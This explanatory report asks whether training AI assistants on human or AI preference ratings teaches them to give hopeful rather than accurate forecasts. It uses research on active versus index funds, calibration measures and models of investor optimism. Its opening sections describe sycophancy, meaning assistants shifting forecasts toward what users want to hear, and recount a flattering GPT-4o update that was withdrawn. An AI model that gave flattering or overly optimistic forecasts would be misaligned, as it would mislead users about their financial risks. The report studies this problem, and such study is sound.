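# Whether AI assistants trained on human preferences learn to favour hopeful forecasts over accurate ones

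## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained to write answers people like. People, or other AI models in their place, compare possible answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the assistant to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Users also ask these assistants to forecast things such as whether a business will survive or an investment will make money. Someone who judges a forecast when it is made cannot yet know whether it is right, and may prefer good news. Training on such judgments might therefore teach an assistant to favour hopeful forecasts over accurate ones.

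Suppose a user asks whether a particular investment fund will beat the market over ten years. One reply puts the chance at about 10% and says the fund's good recent results barely change that estimate. Another emphasises those results and the manager's experience, and concludes that a patient investor can expect to come out ahead. The low estimate is consistent with guidance from the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, that very few funds that try to beat the market do so over long periods, even among those with impressive short-term records. But the user rates the reply now, years before the outcome is known. Some users distrust sales pitches and would prefer the low estimate, while others hope to hear yes. If the optimistic reply is preferred more often than not, and the developer trains on the ratings, the assistant will become more likely to give such replies, even if nobody intended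 it.

In this report, a hopeful forecast is one that is more favourable to the listener than the adviser's best estimate, and that the adviser gives because listeners reward it. An adviser who sincerely believes an overly favourable figure has made a mistake, which is a different problem with different remedies. A language model's best estimate is hard to determine, so the answer will depend heavily on comparing the same model before and after developers train it on approval.

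### Funds, and what the comparison with them can do

An active fund pays a manager to pick investments in order to beat a market index, which is a published basket of shares or bonds. An index fund holds the basket itself. It doesn't need analysts to choose among companies, so it usually charges less, though the SEC cautions in *Index Funds* that not all of them do.

A fund can also beat the index for a while by taking more risk when markets are rising. Alpha is the return left over after accounting for the market's return and the fund's risk. Suppose a fund swings 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market earns 10% more than cash. The fund would be expected to earn 12% more than cash. If it earns 13% more, its alpha is one percentage point. Fund flows are the money that investors move into or out of a fund, so they reflect what investors chose, whatever reasons they might give.

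Investors have long paid for active funds that return less, on average, than cheap index funds. One of several explanations is that they are also buying hope, confidence and a good story. If that is right, and if people who rate AI answers resemble investors, then training on ratings should push assistants towards offering the same things. This is only a prediction. Fund investors commit their own savings for years, in a market full of brokers and advertising, while a rater just compares two pieces of text. Finance research can suggest where to look and what to measure, but it doesn't prove anything about AI by itself.

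### How developers make an assistant

Training begins with a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text, by predicting the next word or fragment of a word across an enormous collection of writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

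A base model has not been trained on people's approval of its answers. Its forecasts can still lean hopeful, because the text it imitates includes many optimistic documents, such as fund brochures and business plans. Any test of whether training on approval makes forecasts more hopeful has to account for the optimism the base model already had.

Post-training is everything developers do after training the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Hired workers wrote those examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Lambert says stronger models now write most of them. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model what a good answer looks like, one word at a time, but never shows it a worse answer to avoid. If the examples are cheerful about people's plans, the model can learn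 to be cheerful before anyone has compared two answers.

In preference training, a judge compares two or more answers to the same request and picks the best. Developers can use these choices in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model on the choices so that it can score new answers. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also train the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This makes each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one while keeping the assistant close to where it started. Neither method checks whether a forecast came true, so accuracy affects training only if it affects the judge's choices.

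Preference training can raise approval and accuracy together, at least where a rater can check the answer against a supplied text. Türkoğlu reports that raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the model had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

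Many training recipes now add a stage that rewards answers a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both go through fine-tuning, then DPO, then this kind of training, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A program cannot yet verify a claim about the next ten years when the model is being trained.

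### Who judges, and when

Paid raters supplied the early judgments. InstructGPT relied on about 40 people, most of them English speakers. Other models now do much of the judging, partly because, by Lambert's estimate, a single human judgment costs a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI judgment less than a cent. The developers of the Arabic-centred model *Jais 2* (2026) assembled more than 200,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers and used a leading language model as the judge. For OLMo 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged about half of some 260,000 pairs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI judgments are less noisy than human ones but more biased. If an AI judge consistently favoured good news, the bias would therefore be hard to detect as noise and could easily pass to the models trained on its judgments.

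Users also judge answers, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two answers side by side. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this signal, in combination with other changes, had probably made the flattery worse.

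It matters whether the person judging an answer has a stake in it. A paid rater who reads a stranger's question about a fund has no savings in it and little reason to want a yes. Some projects try to get raters to judge as the asker would. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of comparisons, asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Lambert mentions the opposite worry, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, that perhaps the person who writes a question should not judge the answers, because that invites sycophancy.

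Nearly all these judges give their ratings before the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main criticism of RLHF. A shopper may rate optimistic advice about a television highly at the end of the conversation, then regret the purchase a week later. The paper proposes hindsight feedback instead, where the judge rates the advice after seeing how it turned out. Still, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early analysis of the HH-RLHF comparisons, found that judges rewarded truthful answers as well as answers that matched the user's beliefs.

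### Optimism, overconfidence, sycophancy and storytelling

The complaint that an assistant "tells users what they want to hear" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Optimism means assigning good outcomes higher probabilities than the rate at which they occur. An adviser who gives each fund a 60% chance of beating the market is optimistic if only 40% of them do. Showing this takes many forecasts, because one fund failing to beat the market proves little.

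Overconfidence is being more certain than the record justifies, whether the forecast is hopeful or gloomy. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers used the word for three different things: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. This report uses only the third meaning. The paper's example is a class of 100 students who were each at least 90% sure of having scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, though 20 of them scored above 5. Those students were too sure that they had done badly, and an adviser who declares that a fund will certainly fail can be overconfident in the same way.

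Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants, against the evidence. An assistant is sycophantic if it would otherwise give a fund a 10% chance of success but says 50% to a user who calls it a sure winner. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. An assistant should agree with a user who doubts the fund, for example, because that user is probably right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours, so an assistant can praise a user while correcting their arithmetic.

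Persuasive storytelling changes people's beliefs by giving them a coherent explanation. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) shows that this takes little false data. In its experiment, advisers and investors saw the same ten years of good and bad results for a made-up company, which had changed its chief executive at some point. The adviser told the investor when the change happened and how likely success was before and after it. In one illustration, the company has a 50% chance of success under a chief executive who arrived in year 6. An adviser who gains when the investor is optimistic moves the arrival to year 3, claims a 72% chance, and lowers the figure for the predecessor so that the account still fits the results. When investors had to choose between the true account and one an adviser had written, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time. Other advisers gained when investors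 were pessimistic, and they also shifted investors' beliefs in the direction they wanted, so a persuasive story can make people more or less hopeful depending on the adviser's incentive.

A story can also change beliefs without arguing for anything. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people clues about which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues were true but irrelevant to who did it. After reading one, people often reset their belief to exactly 50-50, even when the earlier evidence had pointed strongly at one suspect. They almost never did so when the same story included an explicit statement that there was no new information. If the effect carries over to investing, an investor who has rightly concluded that a fund will probably lag could abandon that conclusion after reading a few accurate paragraphs about the manager's career.

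Sycophancy and optimism differ most clearly in the case of a short seller, a trader who borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. An assistant that plays up the company's troubles to please him is both sycophantic and pessimistic about the company. It has also given him a hopeful forecast, because he profits if the share price falls, and an experiment that counted only cheerful predictions would miss that forecast.

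In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tried to separate optimism from sycophancy by asking two models about the prospects of a stranger, the user and the user's friend. The estimates changed by less than two percentage points, which is evidence against explaining the optimism as simply an effort to cheer the user up. The result doesn't show what happens once a user has said what answer he is hoping for, which is how sycophancy usually starts.

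### Calibration, signed error and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated adviser gives events a 40% chance, about 40% of them happen. The signed error of a forecast is the stated probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the average signed error over many forecasts is positive, the adviser's probabilities were too high on average. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

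Suppose four advisers each give ten funds a probability of beating the index next year, and four of the ten funds do.

| Adviser | Forecasts | Average signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 40% for every fund | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sunny | 60% for every fund | +0.20 | 0.28 |
| Gloomy | 20% for every fund | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| Bold | 85% for four funds, of which two win; 10% for six, of which two win | 0 | 0.315 |

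The sunny adviser misses by 0.4 on each of the four winners and by 0.6 on each of the six losers, which gives a Brier score of (4 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.28. The gloomy adviser misses by 0.8 on each winner and 0.2 on each loser, which gives (4 × 0.64 + 6 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.28. Both scores are 0.04 worse than the calibrated adviser's, and 0.04 is the square of their average error of 0.20. Because the errors are squared, the score doesn't show whether an adviser was too hopeful or too gloomy. The bold adviser has the worst Brier score but no lean in either direction, so it is overconfident without being optimistic. Ten forecasts are too few to show that an adviser is biased, because if every fund really had a 60% chance of winning, four or fewer would win about one time in six.

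Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, also hides the direction of the errors. It groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the size of the gaps between those probabilities and how often the events happened, so the sunny and the gloomy adviser would both score 0.20. Cho and Koshiyama make this objection to earlier tests of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does report the direction. Its three AI models answered yes-or-no forecasting questions, and all leaned towards "Yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. But "Yes" can mean a recovery or a war, so a signed error measures optimism only after someone has marked which answer is good and for whom.

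Cho and Koshiyama's own measure uses only a model's forecasts, not outcomes. They ask the model for the chance that a plan succeeds and, separately, for the chance that it fails, then add the two percentages and subtract 100. They interpret a positive result as optimism, but the sum doesn't fully support that interpretation. A model that overestimates both chances is counted as optimistic, while one that gives success 70% and failure 30% scores zero, however rarely the plans succeed. Cho and Koshiyama also report how far each answer is from 50, which helps distinguish such cases, but only outcomes can show whether the 70% was too high.

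## What investors in active funds pay and what they receive

Sharpe (1991) showed in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* that active funds trail index funds on average because of simple addition and subtraction, largely regardless of their managers' talent. He calls investors passive if they hold every share in a market in proportion to its value, and calls all other investors in that market active.

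Suppose the shares in a market are worth $100 billion, of which passive investors own $40 billion and active investors own $60 billion. Over a year the market returns 7%, or $7 billion. Passive investors hold the same mix as the market, so they also earn 7%, or $2.8 billion. That leaves $4.2 billion for the active investors, which is 7% of their $60 billion. If some active investors earn more than 7%, others must earn less. Active investors as a group earn the market return whatever share of the market is passive, and this doesn't depend on any theory of how markets work.

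Those are returns before costs. Active managers pay for research and trade more often, so after costs the average actively managed dollar earns less than the average passively managed dollar.

If the market returns 7% a year for 30 years, $10,000 in an index fund that charges 0.05% a year grows to about $75,100. The same sum in an active fund that matches the market before fees but charges 0.80% grows to about $60,800. The extra fee of 0.75 percentage points a year costs the investor about $14,300, which is more than the original investment.

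Sharpe's result applies only to the average, and he says that some managers can beat passive investors even after costs. The average also covers all active investors, not just funds, so the average fund could beat the market if fund managers regularly profited from trading with less skilled amateurs. They have fewer amateurs to profit from than they used to. French (2008), in *The Cost of Active Investing*, estimates that the share of US stocks owned directly by individuals fell from 47.9% in 1980 to 21.5% in 2007.

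Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, disputes Sharpe's first step. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers change which companies they include, so even passive investors have to trade. Active investors can profit from those trades, so as a group they could be worth some fee. French had already looked for signs that passive investors lose money this way. From 1992 to 2006, Vanguard's fund for the whole US stock market trailed the market by about 0.25 percentage points a year, and its expenses accounted for 0.21 points of that. The fund therefore lost little to active traders, though the comparison would miss any profit active investors made on new shares before public trading began.

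### Performance from the 1960s to the 2000s

In 1996 the economist Martin Gruber asked why investors bought active funds when index funds offered similar services and higher returns. The funds in his sample trailed comparable indexes by about 0.65% a year, according to *Another Puzzle* (1997), CFA Institute's summary of his paper. He also found that some investors chose sensibly. An ordinary mutual fund sells at the value of the shares it holds, so a fund with a good manager costs no more to buy than one with a bad manager. The best performers charged only average fees, and past results helped to predict which funds would do well. Investors who moved money between funds each year gained about 0.99% a year on that money, after adjusting for risk. Gruber concluded that investors "may have been more rational than we have assumed". But a lot of money stayed in funds with poor prospects, and he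 suggested that its owners were unsophisticated, had restricted choices or faced tax obstacles to leaving.

Later work cast doubt on how well a fund's good record predicts its later returns. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Carhart followed 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993. He included the roughly one third that had closed by the end, because funds often close after bad results and leaving them out would overstate the industry's returns. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year. The gap in returns between the best and worst groups was about 24 percentage points in the year used for the ranking and about 8 points in the year after.

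Carhart traced nearly half of the 8-point gap to momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. Some funds happened to hold more of the previous year's winning shares, and they rarely repeated their success. Differences in costs explained much of the rest, except for the unusually poor results of the worst funds. Each extra dollar of expenses reduced returns by at least a dollar. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* reproduces Carhart's result for his own period but finds no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, so investors who bought the previous year's top funds in those years had little reason to expect another good year.

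French estimated the cost of active investing in the US stock market by adding up fund fees, institutions' management costs, hedge fund fees and trading costs. He then subtracted what investors would have paid if they had all held the market passively. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year from 1980 to 2006. In 2006 it was $101.8 billion, or more than $330 for every person in the country. Active investors' research and trading help make share prices more accurate, which benefits everyone, but French offers no evidence on whether society spends too much or too little on this.

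### Skill and luck

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied active US share funds from 1984 to 2006, with an average of about 1,300 funds at a time. Weighted by size, the funds had an alpha of between −0.8% and −1.1% a year after expenses, depending on the risk adjustment, and close to zero before expenses. As a group, the managers matched the market, and their investors fell behind by roughly what the funds charged.

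Even with an average of zero, some managers could be skilled, with their gains offset by other managers' losses. But among so many funds, some will have excellent records through luck alone. To separate skill from luck, Fama and French simulated the industry 10,000 times. The simulated funds had the same ups and downs as real ones, but their true alpha was always zero, so any outstanding record was due to luck. If the best real funds did better than the best simulated ones, some managers were probably skilled.

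After expenses, few funds seemed to have enough skill to cover their costs. Fama and French concluded that true alpha was negative for most funds and perhaps all, including some with excellent records over their whole history. Before expenses, there were more very good and very bad records than luck would produce. The pattern fitted a standard deviation in true alpha of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which would mean that about one manager in six adds more than 1.25% a year before expenses and about one in 44 adds more than 2.5%.

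*Mutual Fund Performance*, which examined the shares that funds held, is more favourable to managers. It found that those shares returned 2.3 percentage points a year more than investors received, and it attributes 1.6 points of the gap to expenses and trading and 0.7 points to cash and other holdings that weren't shares. It concludes that managers picked shares well enough to cover their costs, and that the funds that traded most beat Vanguard's S&P 500 index fund even after fees. But a manager who only covers the costs gives the typical investor no advantage over an index fund.

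Investors who pay higher fees don't seem to get more skilled managers. In *Yet Another Puzzle?*, Gil-Bazo and Ruiz-Verdú (2006) found that funds with higher fees performed worse even before those fees were deducted.

### Results in 2026

Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) covers about 9,200 US funds. It counts an active fund as a success if the fund survives the period and beats the average index fund of the same type, after fees on both sides. These were the success rates for periods ending in June 2026:

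| Type of active fund | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All types | just over 40% | 25% |
| Shares in large US companies | 27% | 13% |
| Shares in mid-sized US companies | 47% | 25% |
| Shares in small US companies | 49% | 29% |
| International shares | 44% | 27% |
| Real estate | 61% | 43% |
| Bonds | 52% | 45% |

The ten-year rates are lower partly because luck tends to even out while fees accumulate. Suppose a fund trails its index by an average of 0.75 percentage points a year, and its yearly result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. It would have about a 44% chance of being ahead after one year, 32% after ten and 21% after thirty. Morningstar also treats closed funds as failures, and more funds close in ten years than in one.

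Over ten years, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds succeeded, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth. Among funds that bought shares in large US companies, the figures were 22% and 9%. An adviser who knew only that a fund was of this type could start from a chance of success of about 13%, then raise it if the fund was cheap or lower it if the fund was expensive. The next ten years may differ from the last ten, but an adviser would need a good reason to put the chance at 50% or 60%.

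The rates for bonds and real estate are much better, so active funds don't always lose. But a success rate doesn't measure skill. Morningstar notes that active bond funds tend to take more credit risk than index funds by lending to borrowers who are less likely to repay. Part of their extra return may be compensation for that risk rather than alpha.

S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes a similar comparison, though it licenses its indexes to fund companies and so has an interest in the result. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 79% in 2025. Only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds investing in small companies outside the US trailed their indexes. Ganti and colleagues point out that larger foreign companies had risen more than small ones,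 so managers of the small-company funds could get ahead by buying companies too large for the index. Sharpe had warned in 1991 that funds can appear to beat a market by holding investments from outside it. Six months is also a short time, and among share funds based in Europe, 65% trailed their indexes over the same six months but 94% did over ten years (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *SPIVA Europe Mid-Year 2026*, 2026).

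### What attracts investors' money

Fund companies can't show investors a manager's skill, so they advertise good past returns to imply that future returns will be good too, according to earlier research cited in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2022). Some funds also buy shares that have recently done well, or change their names to match a fashionable theme.

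The promise is usually weak. Only 0.46% of the US share funds that ranked in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025, according to ETF Trends (2026). If rankings were pure luck, each fund would have a one-in-four chance of making the top quarter each year, and about 0.39% would stay there for all four years.

Ben-David and colleagues studied nearly all the exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that had ever traded in the US share market. Investors can buy and sell ETFs on a stock exchange throughout the day. The first ones, launched in 1993, tracked broad indexes for low fees. As competition pushed fees down, companies launched specialised ETFs that track a single industry or a theme such as cannabis, vegan products or working from home. These funds also follow an index, so no manager picks their shares, but the index is a narrow one, chosen because investors were interested in the subject.

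After adjusting for risk, the specialised funds lost about 6% a year in their first five years, or roughly 30% in total, while broad ETFs stayed close to zero. The losses were mainly due to timing. By the time a fund launched, the shares in its index had usually risen a lot and received favourable news coverage, and the tone of that coverage dropped sharply soon afterwards. High fees mattered less, because the narrow indexes did about as badly before any fees. Professional stock analysts had also been too hopeful, and they kept lowering their growth forecasts for these companies after the launch.

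Money flowed towards broad ETFs with lower fees, while flows into specialised ETFs were unrelated to fees and depended more on past returns. In 2019 specialised funds held 18% of the money in ETFs but earned about 35% of the fees. When the shares in a fund had been in the news a lot, investors responded less to its fee. A good story may therefore make a fund easier to sell at a high fee. But these funds usually offered high recent returns as well as a story, and flows alone can't show how much each attracted investors.

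### Professional buyers

Pension funds and endowments have staff and consultants to choose managers, but they chase past returns too. A 2008 study by Goyal and Wahal examined hiring and firing by 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations responsible for such funds, between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors hired managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, and the margin then disappeared. According to Steve LeCompte's summary of a 2006 draft, newly hired managers of US shares had an excess return of 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% afterwards.

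Sponsors who replaced a manager earned, on average, about the same return as they would have by keeping the old one, so they gained nothing from the trouble and expense of switching. AZ Big Media's *Changing Investment Management Firms Costly* reports Wahal as saying that the sponsors would have earned more with their original managers, but the abstract of the published study supports only the weaker claim that returns would have been about the same.

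Another team, Stewart and three colleagues, did find a loss in data on 7,000 institutional managers from 1985 to 2000, as Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* describes. The previous year's best performers typically attracted almost twice as much new money as the worst performers, but then trailed them by 3.2 percentage points over the next year.

Personal relationships also affect which firms sponsors hire. In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) studied how sponsors placed $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. Sponsors favoured firms with high past returns and firms whose staff they or their consultants already knew. The chosen firms later earned significantly less than the firms the sponsors had passed over. In the published version, Goyal and colleagues (2024) report that a connection influenced hiring about as much as past performance did and brought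 no higher returns. A sponsor who hires an acquaintance may be paying for reassurance, or may find someone familiar easier to check.

Past returns were of some use in predicting how institutional accounts would perform. In related work with Jeffrey Busse, Goyal and Wahal found that the best-performing portfolios of US shares kept their lead for up to a year, and that high fees didn't cancel it out. The portfolios' alpha fell sharply in the year after new money arrived. This resembles Berk and Green's model, in which inflows use up a skilled manager's advantage.

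### The move to index funds

Many investors have moved from active to passive funds over time. Sharpe's 1991 article opens with a 1990 remark from *Forbes* calling index funds "today's fad". By 2006, according to French, institutions had moved a large portion of their US shares from active to passive management. Mutual fund investors were slower, and at the end of 2008 about 87% of the money in share-based mutual funds was still in active ones, according to Chicago Booth's *Active Thinking*, which cites the Investment Company Institute, a trade body. By 2021 US ETFs held more than $7.2 trillion, over a fifth of the money in US investment companies, though that figure includes the specialised funds. ETF Trends reports that in 2026 investors put record amounts into ETFs that track the S&P 500.

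French estimates that the average yearly cost of a mutual fund, including sales charges, also fell from 2.08% in 1980 to 0.95% in 2006. People who still buy active funds have tended to put more of their money in the better ones. In 16 of the 20 categories Morningstar examined, the average dollar in active funds did better over ten years than the average active fund. If investors are paying for hope, either many of them notice the fees and change their minds, or new investors choose differently from old ones.

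### Motives

Fund flows show how much money moved and when, but not what the buyer expected. One investor may buy last year's best fund because she thinks it will win again. Another may know the odds are poor but enjoy having a chance to beat the market. A third may have a workplace pension that offers only active funds. All three purchases look the same in the data, but only the second investor knowingly gives up expected return because she enjoys hoping for a win.

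Investors' behaviour after a loss doesn't show why they bought a fund either. Ben-David and colleagues considered whether people accepted poor returns from specialised ETFs because the themes matched their values. They doubted it, partly because investors tended to withdraw money from these funds later, which suggests disappointment. But someone who bought a fund for the hope it offered might also sell once losses made that hope hard to sustain. To tell the two kinds of investor apart, a researcher would have to ask what return they expected when they bought, or give some of them a more accurate forecast beforehand and see whether they still wanted the fund.

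## Competing explanations of why investors keep paying

Economists disagree about why people keep buying active funds. Investors may enjoy expecting good returns. They may want someone they trust to reassure them, or they may be mistaken about which funds will do well. Advisers may repeat what clients already believe, as some newspapers do for their readers. Investors may also be behaving sensibly in a competitive market that offers no bargains. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but an adviser gains from a hopeful forecast under only some of them.

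### The pleasure of expecting good things

Someone who expects a comfortable retirement can enjoy the prospect for decades beforehand. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models investors who get satisfaction from what they expect as well as from what they later receive. An overly hopeful belief makes these investors happier now, but it also leads to worse decisions because they act on it.

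In the simplest version, the investor chooses investments in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. Well-being over the two periods is

W = ½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)]

Here c is what the investor spends, and u(c) is the satisfaction it brings. Ê is the average under the probabilities the investor believes, and E is the average under the true ones. The first half of the formula is therefore the satisfaction the investor expects, and the second half is the satisfaction the investor gets on average. The investor picks whatever looks best given the beliefs, and Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the beliefs are the ones that maximise W.

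If an investor with accurate beliefs shifts a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one, they immediately enjoy looking ahead more. They also put too much money into the risky investment, but this does little harm, because an amount close to the best is almost as good as the best. For small errors, the gain from anticipation grows in proportion to the error, while the loss from investing too much grows with the square of the error.

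For example, an investor with $10,000 can buy a fund that has a 50% chance each of gaining 40% or losing 30%, while cash earns nothing. Each doubling of wealth gives the investor the same extra satisfaction. The table converts the gain and the cost into guaranteed amounts of money that the investor would consider equivalent.

| Believed chance of a gain | Share of savings in the fund | Gain in anticipation | Cost in actual results |
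|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (accurate) | 42% | $0 | $0 |
| 51% | 48% | $31 | $2 |
| 55% | 71% | $198 | $51 |

An error five times as large brings about six times the benefit but 25 times the harm. Even so, well-being in this example peaks at a sizeable error, when the investor believes the chance of a gain is 76% and borrows to invest nearly twice the $10,000. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that a fuller model could limit how far beliefs stray from reality, and such a limit is probably necessary.

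The model also predicts that people will buy some investments that lose money on average if they offer a small chance of a very large gain. Savers in one German plan, for example, let the bank keep a fifth of each month's savings in exchange for entry to a lottery for €10,000. *Optimal Beliefs, Asset Prices and the Preference for Skewed Returns*, a later paper by Brunnermeier, Gollier and Parker, shows that demand for lottery-like investments can lower their average returns. This explanation fits the specialised ETFs described earlier better than it fits ordinary active funds, which rarely offer a chance of such a large gain.

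Investors in the model are hopeful about their own bets, not necessarily about the market. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a good outcome has a true probability of 75%, but no investor believes that figure. About 78% of investors believe the probability is 82% and buy, while the rest believe it is 38% and bet against it. If hope works this way, the pessimists would welcome a gloomy forecast, as the short seller in the first section would.

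Brunnermeier and Parker cite experiments in which people gave more optimistic probabilities when nothing depended on their answers, and more accurate ones when they had more to lose. These results support the trade-off but make it harder to apply to retirement savings, where people have a lot to lose. Perhaps an extra fee of 0.75 percentage points looks too small each year to worry about.

Purchases don't show whether investors are paying for pleasure, and asking them wouldn't settle it, because Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process behind their optimism as unconscious. Their model also has no adviser. Investors generate the optimism themselves, and an adviser could profit only by making a pleasant belief easier to hold.

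### Paying for reassurance

In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) consider people who are too nervous to invest in shares on their own. They hire a manager they trust, much as patients go to a familiar doctor for routine treatment. This trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising rather than past returns. Trust makes the same investment feel less risky, so in this report's terms the client becomes more certain without becoming more optimistic.

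A client puts a share x of her wealth into a risky fund that should return R more than cash, and the manager charges a fee f. Her satisfaction from the investment is

x(R − f) − (a/2) V x²

where V is the variance of the fund's return and a is her anxiety about taking risk with this manager. Her best choice is x = (R − f)/(aV), so she invests more with a manager who makes her less anxious. That manager can charge more than a rival for an identical fund without losing her. When two managers compete, each sets a fee of

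f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unequally clients trust the two managers. If clients trust both equally, θ is 0 and competition removes the fee. At the other extreme, the managers take a quarter of R. If shares should return 6 percentage points more than cash, they charge 1.5 points and the client keeps 4.5. She trails the market but does better than she would have with her money in the bank.

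Things change when clients have mistaken beliefs about returns. The fee is a fixed fraction k of the extra return, and what matters to a client is the return she believes in, B. She therefore pays a fee of kB and invests (1 − k)B/(aV). The manager's income is the fee multiplied by the amount invested:

income = k(1 − k)B²/(aV)

If B doubles, income quadruples, because the client pays twice the fee on twice the money. Suppose she expects 8 points from a fashionable technology fund that will really return 4, and 4 points from a dull fund that will really return 6. If the funds are equally risky, the manager's income is proportional to 8² + 4² = 80. If he convinced her of the truth, the sum would be 4² + 6² = 52, and his income would be 35% lower. So he sells her the technology fund at a high fee and doesn't correct her.

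This is sycophancy as defined in the first section. Managers in the model can't change clients' beliefs, but if they could, the same formula would reward them for making pessimistic clients more hopeful and penalise them for making optimistic clients less so.

Concern for reputation can push the other way. A manager who buys the unpopular investment will probably beat his clients' expectations and look skilled. Gennaioli and colleagues show that if clients trust all managers equally, the managers never all pander, since competition has already removed the profit from doing so. For clients who would never leave their manager, pandering wins when

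δ × s(1 + s)/(1 + 2s) < (H² − C²)/(2HM)

Here δ is the weight the manager gives to future income, and s is the variance of managers' skill divided by the variance of luck. H and C are the returns the client expects from the popular and unpopular investments. M is the sum of her errors about those two returns. In this version of the formula, the two errors are equal in size.

Fama and French's estimates imply that skill varies by about 1.25 points between managers. If luck varies by 5 points a year, s is 0.0625, and the left side is only 0.06 even for a manager who cares as much about next year as this one. If a client expects 8 points from the popular investment and 5 from the unpopular one, but the truth is the reverse, the right side is 0.41. Pandering is clearly the better choice for the manager, because one year's return reveals too little about skill to build a reputation on.

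Some of the evidence that Gennaioli and colleagues cite for the link between trust and risk-taking comes from Chalmers and Reuter, who studied people whose circumstances made them likely to use an adviser. For every 1% move in the market, the portfolios of people who used an adviser moved about 0.4 percentage points more than the portfolios of those who didn't. But people already willing to take risks may be more likely to hire advisers.

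A laboratory test in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, by Weber, Germann and Loos, avoids that problem. Participants first played a game that showed how much money each manager returned when trusted with it. They then took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy managers, even when those managers charged more. But returning money is real evidence of honesty, so this trust may be more sensible than trust inspired by a good advertisement.

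Neither result explains why reassurance should come with stock picking. An adviser could calm a client just as well while buying her an index fund, and the managers in the basic model only match the market before fees. The theory better explains why people pay for advice than why so much of the money goes into active funds. It also assumes that nervous investors can't buy even an index fund on their own, although millions of people now buy index funds without an adviser.

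### Mistakes about performance and effort

Investors may just be wrong about which funds will do well. A common error is to expect recent returns to continue. With the same figures for skill and luck, if a fund beats its index by 10 points in a year, the best estimate of its manager's advantage rises by only about 0.6 points, which a typical active fee would absorb. An investor who expects even half of the 10 points to recur will pay the fee, whether or not they prefer hopeful forecasts.

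Otuteye and Siddiquee (2020), in *Underperformance of Actively Managed Portfolios*, add that some clients know little about investing, feel intimidated by it, or leave their money where it is. Inertia is enough to explain why someone who bought an active fund in 1995 and never looked at it again is still paying its fees.

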